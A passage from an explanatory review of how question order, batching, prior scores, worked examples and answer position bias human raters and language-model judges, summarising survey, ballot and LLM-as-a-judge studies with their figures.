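Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of BERT models, a type of language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels were the least accurate. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. The one-screen models' predictions also agreed less with the other models' predictions (0.68 to 0.75) than the others agreed among themselves (0.86 to 0.90), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

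Changing only the order of the questions mattered less. The trained models detected hate speech with 70.4% accuracy when the question about it came first for each tweet, and 68.1% when it came second. These models classify single tweets, so the figures may not apply to reward models, which learn from comparisons.

Language models that label data are also sensitive to layout, though not always in the same way as people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. On average, the models applied the hate-speech label about 3 points more often when it came second in a reply than when it came first, whereas people applied it less often when it came second. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the rate at which people applied the offensive-language label by 6.0 points, but raised the models' rate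 by 2.7 points when the offensive-language question came first. Individual models differed widely from these averages.

### Many items in one prompt

Putting many items in one prompt saves the cost of repeating the instructions, but it can change the verdicts. When Reiter and colleagues put six tweets in each prompt instead of one, the rate of offensive-language labels fell by 5.9 points on average. The rate of hate-speech labels rose in three models and fell in four, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. Repeating the same prompt would not have revealed these shifts, because each model gave mostly the same labels from run to run.

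Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured how one verdict affects the next. They gave three model judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Each prompt contained all 30 proposals, and the judge accepted or rejected them one after another. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The 95% interval for the gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points.

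Some of this gap could arise without any carryover. Each proposal appears only once in a batch, so when the judge has just accepted one, the other 29 are slightly weaker on average. This alone could produce a gap of up to 1/29, or 3.4 points. Li and Ding also fit a statistical model that avoids the problem by estimating the quality of each proposal and the strictness of the judge in each batch. It still shows contrast in all three judges. If a proposal has a 50% chance of acceptance when it follows only rejections, that chance falls to about 37% for Gemini and 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the judge has just accepted the previous proposal.

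The judges differed in how many earlier verdicts mattered and in how they treated the first proposal:

| Judge | Proposals accepted | Earlier verdicts that matter | Effect of being first (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | The last one | −0.528 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.5% | Up to three back, mainly the last and the third-last | Borderline |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | The last three | +1.879 |

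The last column compares the first proposal with one that follows only rejections. Being first multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 0.6 for Gemini and 6.5 for Claude. For Gemini, being first lowers the odds about as much as following an acceptance does, so its acceptance rate barely changes through the batch. Claude's rate changes a lot. When Li and Ding used the fitted model to simulate a batch of six equally good proposals, Claude accepted the first 91% of the time, the second 42%, and the later ones between 51% and 54%. The second proposal does worst because it nearly always follows an acceptance.

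These judges rated proposals one at a time, and Li and Ding did not test batches of pairwise comparisons. In such a batch, a contrast effect might lead a judge to avoid choosing "A" twice in a row, or a strong pair might make the next pair look worse. The second effect would matter less, because it could make both outputs look worse without changing which one wins.

When a judge works through a batch, the earlier items and its verdicts on them both stay in the prompt, and either could cause the carryover. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) edited a single reply to separate the two and found that both contribute.

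They also tested shuffling the batch several times and taking a majority vote as a remedy. A flip is a change in an item's verdict when the evaluator divides the items into batches differently. Votes over nine orders still left 52% to 60% of the flips. Shuffling cannot cancel the effect of which items share the prompt, although that effect accounts for only 11% to 22% of the underlying difference between divisions.

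A small effect on the underlying judgment can flip many verdicts because a verdict has only two values and items near the borderline need little to cross it. In Xie and Alanwar's model, the flip rate grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds. A source that contributes 16% of that variance can therefore produce 40% as many flips as all the sources together, since the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. They recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt. Evaluators can recover most of the extra cost by caching the instructions so that the model doesn't reprocess them for each item.

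A similar problem arises when a judge checks one answer against several criteria in a single reply. This lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). The smaller of the two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, also became more likely to mark a criterion as met, and the size of the increase depended on the criterion's place in the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

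### Earlier scores in the prompt

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for it when GPT-4 scored summaries on four qualities in one reply. GPT-4 scored coherence first and consistency with the facts of the article second. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. This does not prove anchoring, because GPT-4 might have failed to tell the two qualities apart even in separate prompts.

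A second experiment by Stureborg and colleagues is better evidence because it changed the scoring order. When GPT-3.5 Turbo scored coherence first, its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.400. The correlation was 0.359 when it scored coherence third and 0.368 when it scored it fourth. The drop is small, but it suggests that scores already in the reply interfered with later ones.

In many systems, a judge scores a draft, sends it back for revision if the score is too low, and then judges the new version with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how the old score affects the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight model judges scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 needed for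 acceptance.

The judges saw each text under three conditions: with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with a note that also gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4 and had nothing to do with the text. Each judge scored each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperature settings, which produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the full history with no history:

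| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, though for Llama-3.3-70B it was tiny. Neither of the two increases in acceptance was significant. Across all the judges, the effect was weakest for code review (−0.05) and ranged from −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of text.

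Whether this is anchoring is less clear. If the old score worked as an anchor, a 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with the full history, but the value of the old score made almost no difference. On a summary, by contrast, each extra point in the old score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. The full history also included the attempt number, and Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test a version with an irrelevant number, so they cannot say which part of the history caused the drop.

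A judge might also treat a low score from an earlier evaluator as evidence that something is wrong with the text. That would be reasonable if the score were genuine, and the judges could not have known it was random. The experiment still shows that the second score depends on the first, so anyone who counts it as an independent opinion will be too confident in the result.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary. With the ordinary prompt, the history lowered the average score by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.63 points when the prompt required step-by-step analysis of each criterion, and 0.46 when it warned the model to disregard earlier scores. However, the warning removed the link between old and new scores, so anyone who tested only for that link would have wrongly concluded that the warning worked.

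The warning worked better on a classification task, in which GPT-4.1 judged whether 219 marketing campaign messages complied with the rules. It was right 76.3% of the time with no history, but only 68.5% when the prompt contained a wrong label from a supposed earlier check. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% in both cases. Step-by-step analysis did not clearly help either, and it lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without history.

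An older classifier had actually mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it did not see the old label, and 11.3% when it did. This is a serious problem for systems that use a second judge to catch the first one's errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the most direct safeguard is to leave irrelevant history out of the prompt.

The order of scores may matter when a judge needs to see earlier ones, such as when a model reads several reviews before deciding whether to accept a paper. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, estimated how much weight each review carried in decisions on 50 papers. The first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees, but 50 papers are too few to measure a difference of this size precisely.

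### Worked examples

Evaluators often show a judge a few items with the correct verdicts before the item it must assess. These examples are much like earlier items in a batch, except that the evaluator chose the verdicts. If most of those verdicts are "Yes", the judge may learn that "Yes" is the usual verdict as well as what a good output looks like.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tests this with questions about videos. Each example in the prompt contained a question, the correct answer, a model's answer and a Yes or No verdict. Each set had four examples, with one, two or three "Yes" verdicts. The paper concludes that the resulting bias is directional rather than symmetric, so evaluators cannot assume that too many "Yes" verdicts distort a judge as much as too many "No" verdicts.

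Such experiments are hard to interpret. The model that wrote the answers saw the examples too, so a change in verdicts could reflect a change in the answers. The set with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types. The experiment includes a comparison that keeps the answers fixed, which separates the judge's behaviour from changes in the answers, and it repeats the test with a single example.

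Unbalanced examples are easy to produce by accident. If half of the available examples have a "Yes" verdict and an evaluator picks four at random, the four split evenly between "Yes" and "No" only 37.5% of the time. If 80% of the available examples are "Yes", about 82% of random sets of four contain at least three "Yes" verdicts. In a prompt for pairwise comparisons, the verdicts would be "A" and "B", so an unbalanced set might push the judge towards one position.

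The order of the examples could also matter. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that it can change how language models perform on other tasks. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* keeps the order fixed to prevent it from distorting the results on balance, so the paper does not measure the size of any effect of order on the judge.

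## How the order of two options affects people

The order of the options within a question can also change the answer. In some survey experiments, people lean towards the last option. In others they lean towards the first, and in many they lean towards neither. According to the best-known explanation, the direction depends on whether people hear the options or read them.

### Hearing the options and reading them

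To answer a survey question carefully, people have to understand it, search their memory for anything relevant, combine what they find into a judgment, and match that judgment to an option. People who satisfice take the same steps with less care. They mostly look for reasons to choose the option they are thinking about and stop at the first option that seems acceptable, so whichever option they consider first has an advantage.

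When an interviewer reads two options aloud, people usually consider the second one first. They have barely started to think about the first option when the interviewer reads the second. They can then think about the second during the pause that follows, and they also remember it better. They find reasons to choose it and may never properly return to the first. This produces a recency effect, meaning that people are more likely to choose an option when it is read last.

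When people read options on a card, screen or ballot, they can start at the top and take their time. They give the first option the most thought, and if it seems good enough, they may only glance at the rest. The first option can also become the standard for judging the others. Written options should therefore produce primacy.

The theory also predicts that order should affect people most when a question is hard, when they find careful thinking difficult, or when they have little interest in the answer, because they satisfice more under these conditions. Someone who weighs both options fully should choose the same one in either order.

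The 1984 General Social Survey tested the prediction that people favor earlier options when the options are printed. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities of a child and asked for the three most desirable. When "has good manners" was first on the card, 26.4% of people chose it, compared with 10.1% when it was last. For "is honest", the share fell from 65.7% in third place to 48.4% in eleventh. For several qualities, order had a larger effect on people with less education and smaller vocabularies. The people who saw the standard order were better educated than those who saw the other order, so the two groups were not perfectly comparable. People also have much more reason to stop early with a list of 13 than with a pair.

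### Telephone surveys with two options

The best evidence on pairs comes from options read aloud to people. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 split-ballot experiments from 149 telephone surveys that Gallup ran between 1995 and 2000. The experiments each reversed the order of a question's two options and averaged 853 respondents.

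| Result | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Significant recency | 19.2% |
| Recency, not significant | 42.7% |
| No difference | 1.1% |
| Primacy, not significant | 35.2% |
| Significant primacy | 1.8% |

On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it came last instead of first, which corresponds to a first-position share of about 48.9%. Significant primacy effects were no more common than expected by chance. Many of the non-significant results probably reflect real effects too small to detect, because the standard error in a survey of 853 people can be as large as 3.4 points.

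Recency, the shift towards the last option, was larger for harder questions. Holbrook and colleagues scored difficulty from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences, the words per sentence and the letters per word. The shift was about 1.8 points larger for each 0.1 rise in difficulty, and 1.9 points larger when the options were complete sentences than when they were single words.

The average shift fell with education, from 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school to 2.62 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.57 among those with at least some college. Difficulty had a strong effect in the first two groups and almost none in the third, as the theory predicts. Age made no difference, although an earlier study had found larger effects in older people. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that education explains that earlier result, because older Americans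 at the time had much less schooling than younger ones.

The recency effect also depended on the question's structure. It was strongest in questions like "Which of the following…", which make clear that options will follow. It was 1.5 points weaker in questions that sound complete before the options arrive, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Some people may form an answer after the first sentence and then just listen for the option that matches it. The effect in questions of the form "Do you think that President Bill Clinton is trustworthy or dangerous?" did not differ significantly from the effect in "Which of the following" questions.

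To check this explanation, Holbrook and colleagues timed interviewers' pauses in recordings of 71 interviews. The interviewers paused for 0.38 seconds after the opening sentence of a question that sounded complete, and for 0.32 seconds between the two options of a "Do you think" question. This is weak support, because the recordings contained only one question of each kind and the difference was borderline significant.

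Recency also grew by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or about 1.5 points per 50 questions. Tiredness may explain the increase, but the number of earlier questions had no significant effect on recency among the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer.

Every experiment randomized the order of the options, but not the difficulty or structure of the questions. Hard questions may, for example, also have covered topics on which people had weaker opinions. The evidence that hearing the options produces a recency effect is therefore stronger than the evidence about what makes that effect larger.

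### Names on a ballot

Elections provide much larger experiments with printed options. Before each election, California draws the letters of the alphabet at random and orders candidates' names by the resulting alphabet. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) used this lottery to study 29,076 local elections between 1995 and 2021.

Candidates listed first on the ballot won 33% of the vote on average, compared with 22.9% for the others. Most of this gap arises because candidates in smaller races are more likely to be listed first and also win larger shares of the vote on average. In a race with two candidates, half are listed first and the average share is 50%, while in a race with ten, both figures are 10%. After adjusting for the number of candidates, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote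 share and 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points to their chance of winning.

The effect was largest for low-profile offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and it was not significant for mayor. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) found a similar difference in California's statewide elections. In general elections, where the ballot shows each candidate's party, order had no detectable effect on major-party candidates. In primaries, where party labels do not help voters choose, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first.

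Effects can be larger when voters know very little. Grant's study of the 2014 Texas primaries and runoffs, quoted in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), found that moving a candidate from last to first on the ballot added nearly ten percentage points to their vote share in low-profile races, such as those for judges. The effect was small in a few well-known races.

These results support the prediction that people favour the first printed option, especially when they have little other information. The effect may be weaker for raters, who have the full text of both outputs on the screen, than for voters who know only a candidate's name.

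### Raters and AI outputs

It is hard to predict whether raters will favor the first or the second output. They usually read the outputs, which suggests primacy, and a rater who likes the first reply and skims the second would fit that prediction. But a rater who reads two long replies to the end before deciding has the second one fresher in mind, much like someone who hears the options over the telephone. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, complained that the conditions for primacy and recency were poorly specified and that findings often seemed inconsistent. The later telephone experiments clarified what happens when people hear short options, but they provide little evidence about what happens when people read long ones.

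The large dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows a small lean towards the second of two AI replies. Three to five raters compared most pairs. They first scored each reply on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose the better reply and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both replies as invalid but could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar verdicts for each pair and rounded the result, so a pair could still end up with no winner.

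| Overall verdict | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| Better or much better | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Total | 36.5% | 41.6% |

The second reply won 5.1 points more often than the first, and 3.7 of those points came from pairs where the winner was only slightly better. We would expect this if order mainly affects close decisions.

However, Wang and colleagues point out that the stronger models may have supplied more of the second replies. Suppose every pair contains one reply from a stronger model, which wins 75% of the time in either position. If that model's reply comes second in 55% of pairs, the second reply wins 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5% of comparisons, a 5-point lead without any position bias. The concentration in close pairs doesn't rule this out, since the stronger model's replies might often be only slightly better.

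The separate helpfulness scores also do not show whether the second replies were better or only benefited from coming second. The second reply scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Better second replies would be favoured in both the scores and the comparisons, but an order effect could produce the same pattern, because raters scored both replies in the same sitting. Showing each pair in both orders to different raters would separate the two explanations.

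Measuring position bias in raters requires knowing the positions in which they saw the replies. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined human preferences from three datasets, including votes from Arena. They randomly relabelled the replies as A and B after people had voted. In the combined data, people preferred the second reply almost exactly half the time, but the relabelled data would show an even split even if every voter had chosen the reply on the left.

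### Whether there is a preference to disturb

When the order of two options affects which one people choose, it may be distorting a preference, but sometimes people may have no preference to distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers who train models on human feedback rarely check whether raters' answers reflect real preferences.

They draw on two ideas from research on opinions. The first is the *non-attitude*, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one interview to the next. The second is the *constructed preference*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A rater choosing between a cautious reply and a bold one may decide differently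 depending on whether safety or usefulness comes to mind first.

A person with a non-attitude has no reason to choose one output over the other, so position could easily determine their choice. A person constructing a preference does respond to the content, but the output they read first may affect which qualities they look for in the second.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistent raters are by looking for cases where the same person had scored the same or very similar material more than once. They found 683 such pairs of scores in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 pairs (19.9%).

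They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases with the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to measurement problems, such as a rater not reading carefully, and one to a real preference that was not yet firm. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

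These categories depend on how the researchers interpreted each case. The 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so the figures do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

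Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings. The scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

These scores are all for single items. A person might score a reply at 54 one day and 87 another because they used the scale differently, and still prefer it to the same rival both times. Ghafouri and colleagues list changing the presentation order as a useful test of whether raters are satisficing, but they did not analyse any swapped pairs. They found that many scores are unstable, which makes order effects plausible but does not measure them.

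*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has more direct evidence on pairs. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which used stored information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called the winner "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, so it is compatible with raters choosing at random.

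Very different raters can produce the same agreement rate of 68%. If raters mildly favour one option in every comparison and pick it 80% of the time, two independent judgments agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The rate is also 68% if raters have a completely firm preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the second case, the order of the options could decide nearly two thirds of the comparisons without overriding any preference.

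The order of the answers may have affected the agreement rate. A rater who favoured one side would have seemed more consistent than they were if the answers stayed in the same places after three days, and less consistent if they were swapped. The paper does not report whether the answers changed places.

### Comparisons with a clear winner

Many comparisons are easy. If one answer is correct and the other is nonsense, nearly everyone will choose the correct one in either order. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that judgments about clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences. They are mainly concerned with questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

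The other evidence mostly supports the reply. Order had little effect on well-known candidates, and in HelpSteer2-Preference the lean was small when the winner was rated more than slightly better. But even strong verdicts can change, since people in the three-day test failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" choices.

Close comparisons are also common. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs had no overall winner and another 33% had a winner that was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues excluded the pairs without a winner when training reward models, which removed some of the comparisons that order could most easily change, but they kept the pairs with a slight preference.

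The size of an order effect therefore depends on which outputs people compare. Suppose order matters only in close pairs, where an output gains 10 points from being second. If a fifth of the pairs are close, the average gain is 2 points. If the two models are similar in quality and three fifths of the pairs are close, the average gain is 6 points, even though the raters are no more sensitive to order.

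## How much the order of two answers affects model judges

Two papers in 2023 showed that swapping the order of two answers could change which one a model judge preferred. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Peiyi Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions just by choosing the order. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4, their most consistent judge, chose the same winner in both orders for 65% of the pairs.

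Judges have improved since then, but unevenly. On standard benchmarks, a typical judge tested in 2026 changes fewer than one in five verdicts when the two answers are swapped. Some recent models still change more than half of their verdicts when the two texts are nearly identical.

### Results on standard benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in more than 150,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's answers to the same 80 questions, and had to pick a winner. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, they compared answers from ten models with a human's answers and could call a tie. The table shows six of the judges. The lean is −1 if a judge picks the first answer for every pair in both orders, and 1 if it always picks the second.

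| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, MT-Bench | Same verdict in both orders, DevBench | Lean, MT-Bench | Lean, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 83% | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 76% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 89% | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 80% | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 57% | 66% | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 23% | 0.18 | 0.75 |

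Swapping the answers changed 18% of GPT-4's verdicts, and random variation explains only part of that. When Shi and colleagues ran some of the prompts three times each, GPT-4 gave its most common verdict in 97% of the MT-Bench runs. At that rate, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest study of newer judges, *Reliability without Validity*. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, the newest from March 2026, and gave 16 of the models a swap test on two benchmarks. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

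Norman and colleagues also measured how far each of the 21 judges' first-position share on MT-Bench was from 50%. The share was within 6 points of 50% for 17 judges, and 0.2 points away for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest gaps were 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, although both gave almost the same verdicts when the same prompts were repeated. Newer and larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from an even split, compared with 1.3 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but they turned off built-in reasoning in both models, so these figures may not apply to the models' normal use.

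There is less evidence about models released later in 2026. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, gave 15 language-model judges 1,850 pairs of answers in both orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most stable when the order was swapped, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 points more accurate on a larger set of judgments that included all of these pairs. JEV, the small commercial model that Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested, changed its verdict on 95 pairs, or 5.1%.

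*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. Twelve judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on each. The table shows eight of the judges and the average of all twelve. The last column covers the pairs remaining after the other three columns, which the judge called a tie in only one order.

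| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Same verdict in both orders | Tie in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% | 21.3% |
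| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 19.7% |
| Average of 12 | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% | 16.0% |

Judges varied widely around the average. The strongest kept more than 80% of their verdicts when the order was reversed, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the first slot in both orders for nearly half the comparisons. Qwen3-32B chose the two slots about equally often but still changed almost a third of its verdicts.

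### Results on closer pairs

Judges did much worse on a benchmark that LechMazur (2026) published on the social network X in April. Each judge compared two lightly edited versions of the same short story, in both orders. Among the pairs where it picked a winner both times, the median model changed its pick when the order changed in 45% of cases. GPT-5.4 was the worst, at 66%, which is more than random variation alone can produce. On average, models picked the first story 63% of the time. Many also scored a story higher when it came first, by an average of 0.26 points on a seven-point scale.

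Summaries of the same article can also be hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order changed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

Wedgwood and colleagues took replies from datasets of human preferences and removed questions with an objectively correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second reply in 61.2% of about 27,700 pairs, compared with 53.1% for GPT-5.1 and 52.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair appeared in only one random order, so these figures give only a minimum for how often each model would change its choice if the order were swapped. Claude chose the first reply in 38.8% of pairs, so it would have changed its choice on at least 22% of all pairs if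 it had seen each one in both orders.

The order of two texts also affects models that choose between products or films. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models tend to prefer descriptions written by models to those written by people, which they called AI–AI bias. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed their data, including 27 runs that recorded how often the model chose the text listed first. Across those runs, order decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

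### Why the figures differ

How close two answers are in quality explains some of the difference. Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the quality gap was larger, while the length of the prompt mattered very little. But they measured the gap from the judges' own verdicts, which partly guarantees the first result.

To see why, let W be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders, and L the share that it loses in both. Shi and colleagues count every tie and every flip as half a win, and define the quality gap as the distance between the model's overall win rate and 50%. The ties and flips then cancel out, which leaves

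quality gap = |W − L| / 2

The judge is consistent on at least W + L of the pairs, so its consistency is at least twice the gap. If a model's overall win rate is 90%, the gap is 40 points and consistency must be at least 80%. If the judge flips on every pair, the gap is zero, however different the answers are.

Better evidence comes from pairs that were close before anyone judged them. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs when GPT-3.5 had written both answers, but on 82% when Shi and colleagues compared Vicuna with 30 different models. The lightly edited stories, which were close by design, had some of the highest flip rates. These studies differ in other ways too, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to closeness.

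How close a pair is also depends on the judge. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. The flip rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%. These two were also the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, choosing the correct answer about 96% of the time. Two maths solutions may look equally good to a weak judge, while a judge that can find the mistake in one clearly prefers the other.

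Li and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single judge, JEV, which outputs a probability for each verdict. Only 3 of its 95 flips were on pairs where its confidence was 90% or more.

The criterion can affect how much order matters as much as the choice of judge does. In *LLMAdBench*, which compares answers containing advertisements, GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent verdicts after the answers were swapped in 13.1% of cases for overall preference, but in 51.6% for a criterion about clicks. Grok-4.1's figures were 18.3% and 43.6%. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges favoured the first reply most on relevance and least on naturalness. The judges applied every criterion to the same pairs, so differences between the pairs cannot explain the variation.

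The bias towards the first reply was also more than twice as strong in English, Norwegian and Spanish as in Hindi, Yoruba and French. This difference may not be due to language, since the English set includes summarisation tasks that the others lack, and its replies came from older models.

The wording of the judging prompt can also change the verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases. The test covered only ten questions and two judges, and it did not measure whether the new wording changed the position bias. But it shows that two studies can get different verdicts from the same judge on the same answers if they word the prompt differently.

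GPT-5.4 illustrates how much the setting matters. It was the worst judge in LechMazur's benchmark, but the only judge in *LLMAdBench* with no statistically clear lean on overall preference under either condition tested. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so we cannot say which difference was responsible.

Some of the disagreement is only about how to count ties. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* reversed the winner in 19.2% of comparisons and called a tie in only one order in another 16.0%. The flip rate is 19% or 35%, depending on whether those ties count as flips. LechMazur leaves out pairs where the judge did not pick a winner both times, which can make a judge that often declines to choose look more consistent. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but that figure covers only 55% of its cases. The tie option can also change the verdicts, as a later section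 explains.

Random variation causes some reversed verdicts in every swap test, but usually far fewer than order does. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a Qwen 3.5 model comparing edited images reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the images swapped places and 10.5% when it received the same request again. Ayyagari ran each of 80 prompts ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict all ten times for 92.5% of the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for about 80%, so most of the random variation came from a minority of prompts.

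A model's lean toward the first or second answer can change between runs. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on one day. It chose the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

### No general rule of primacy

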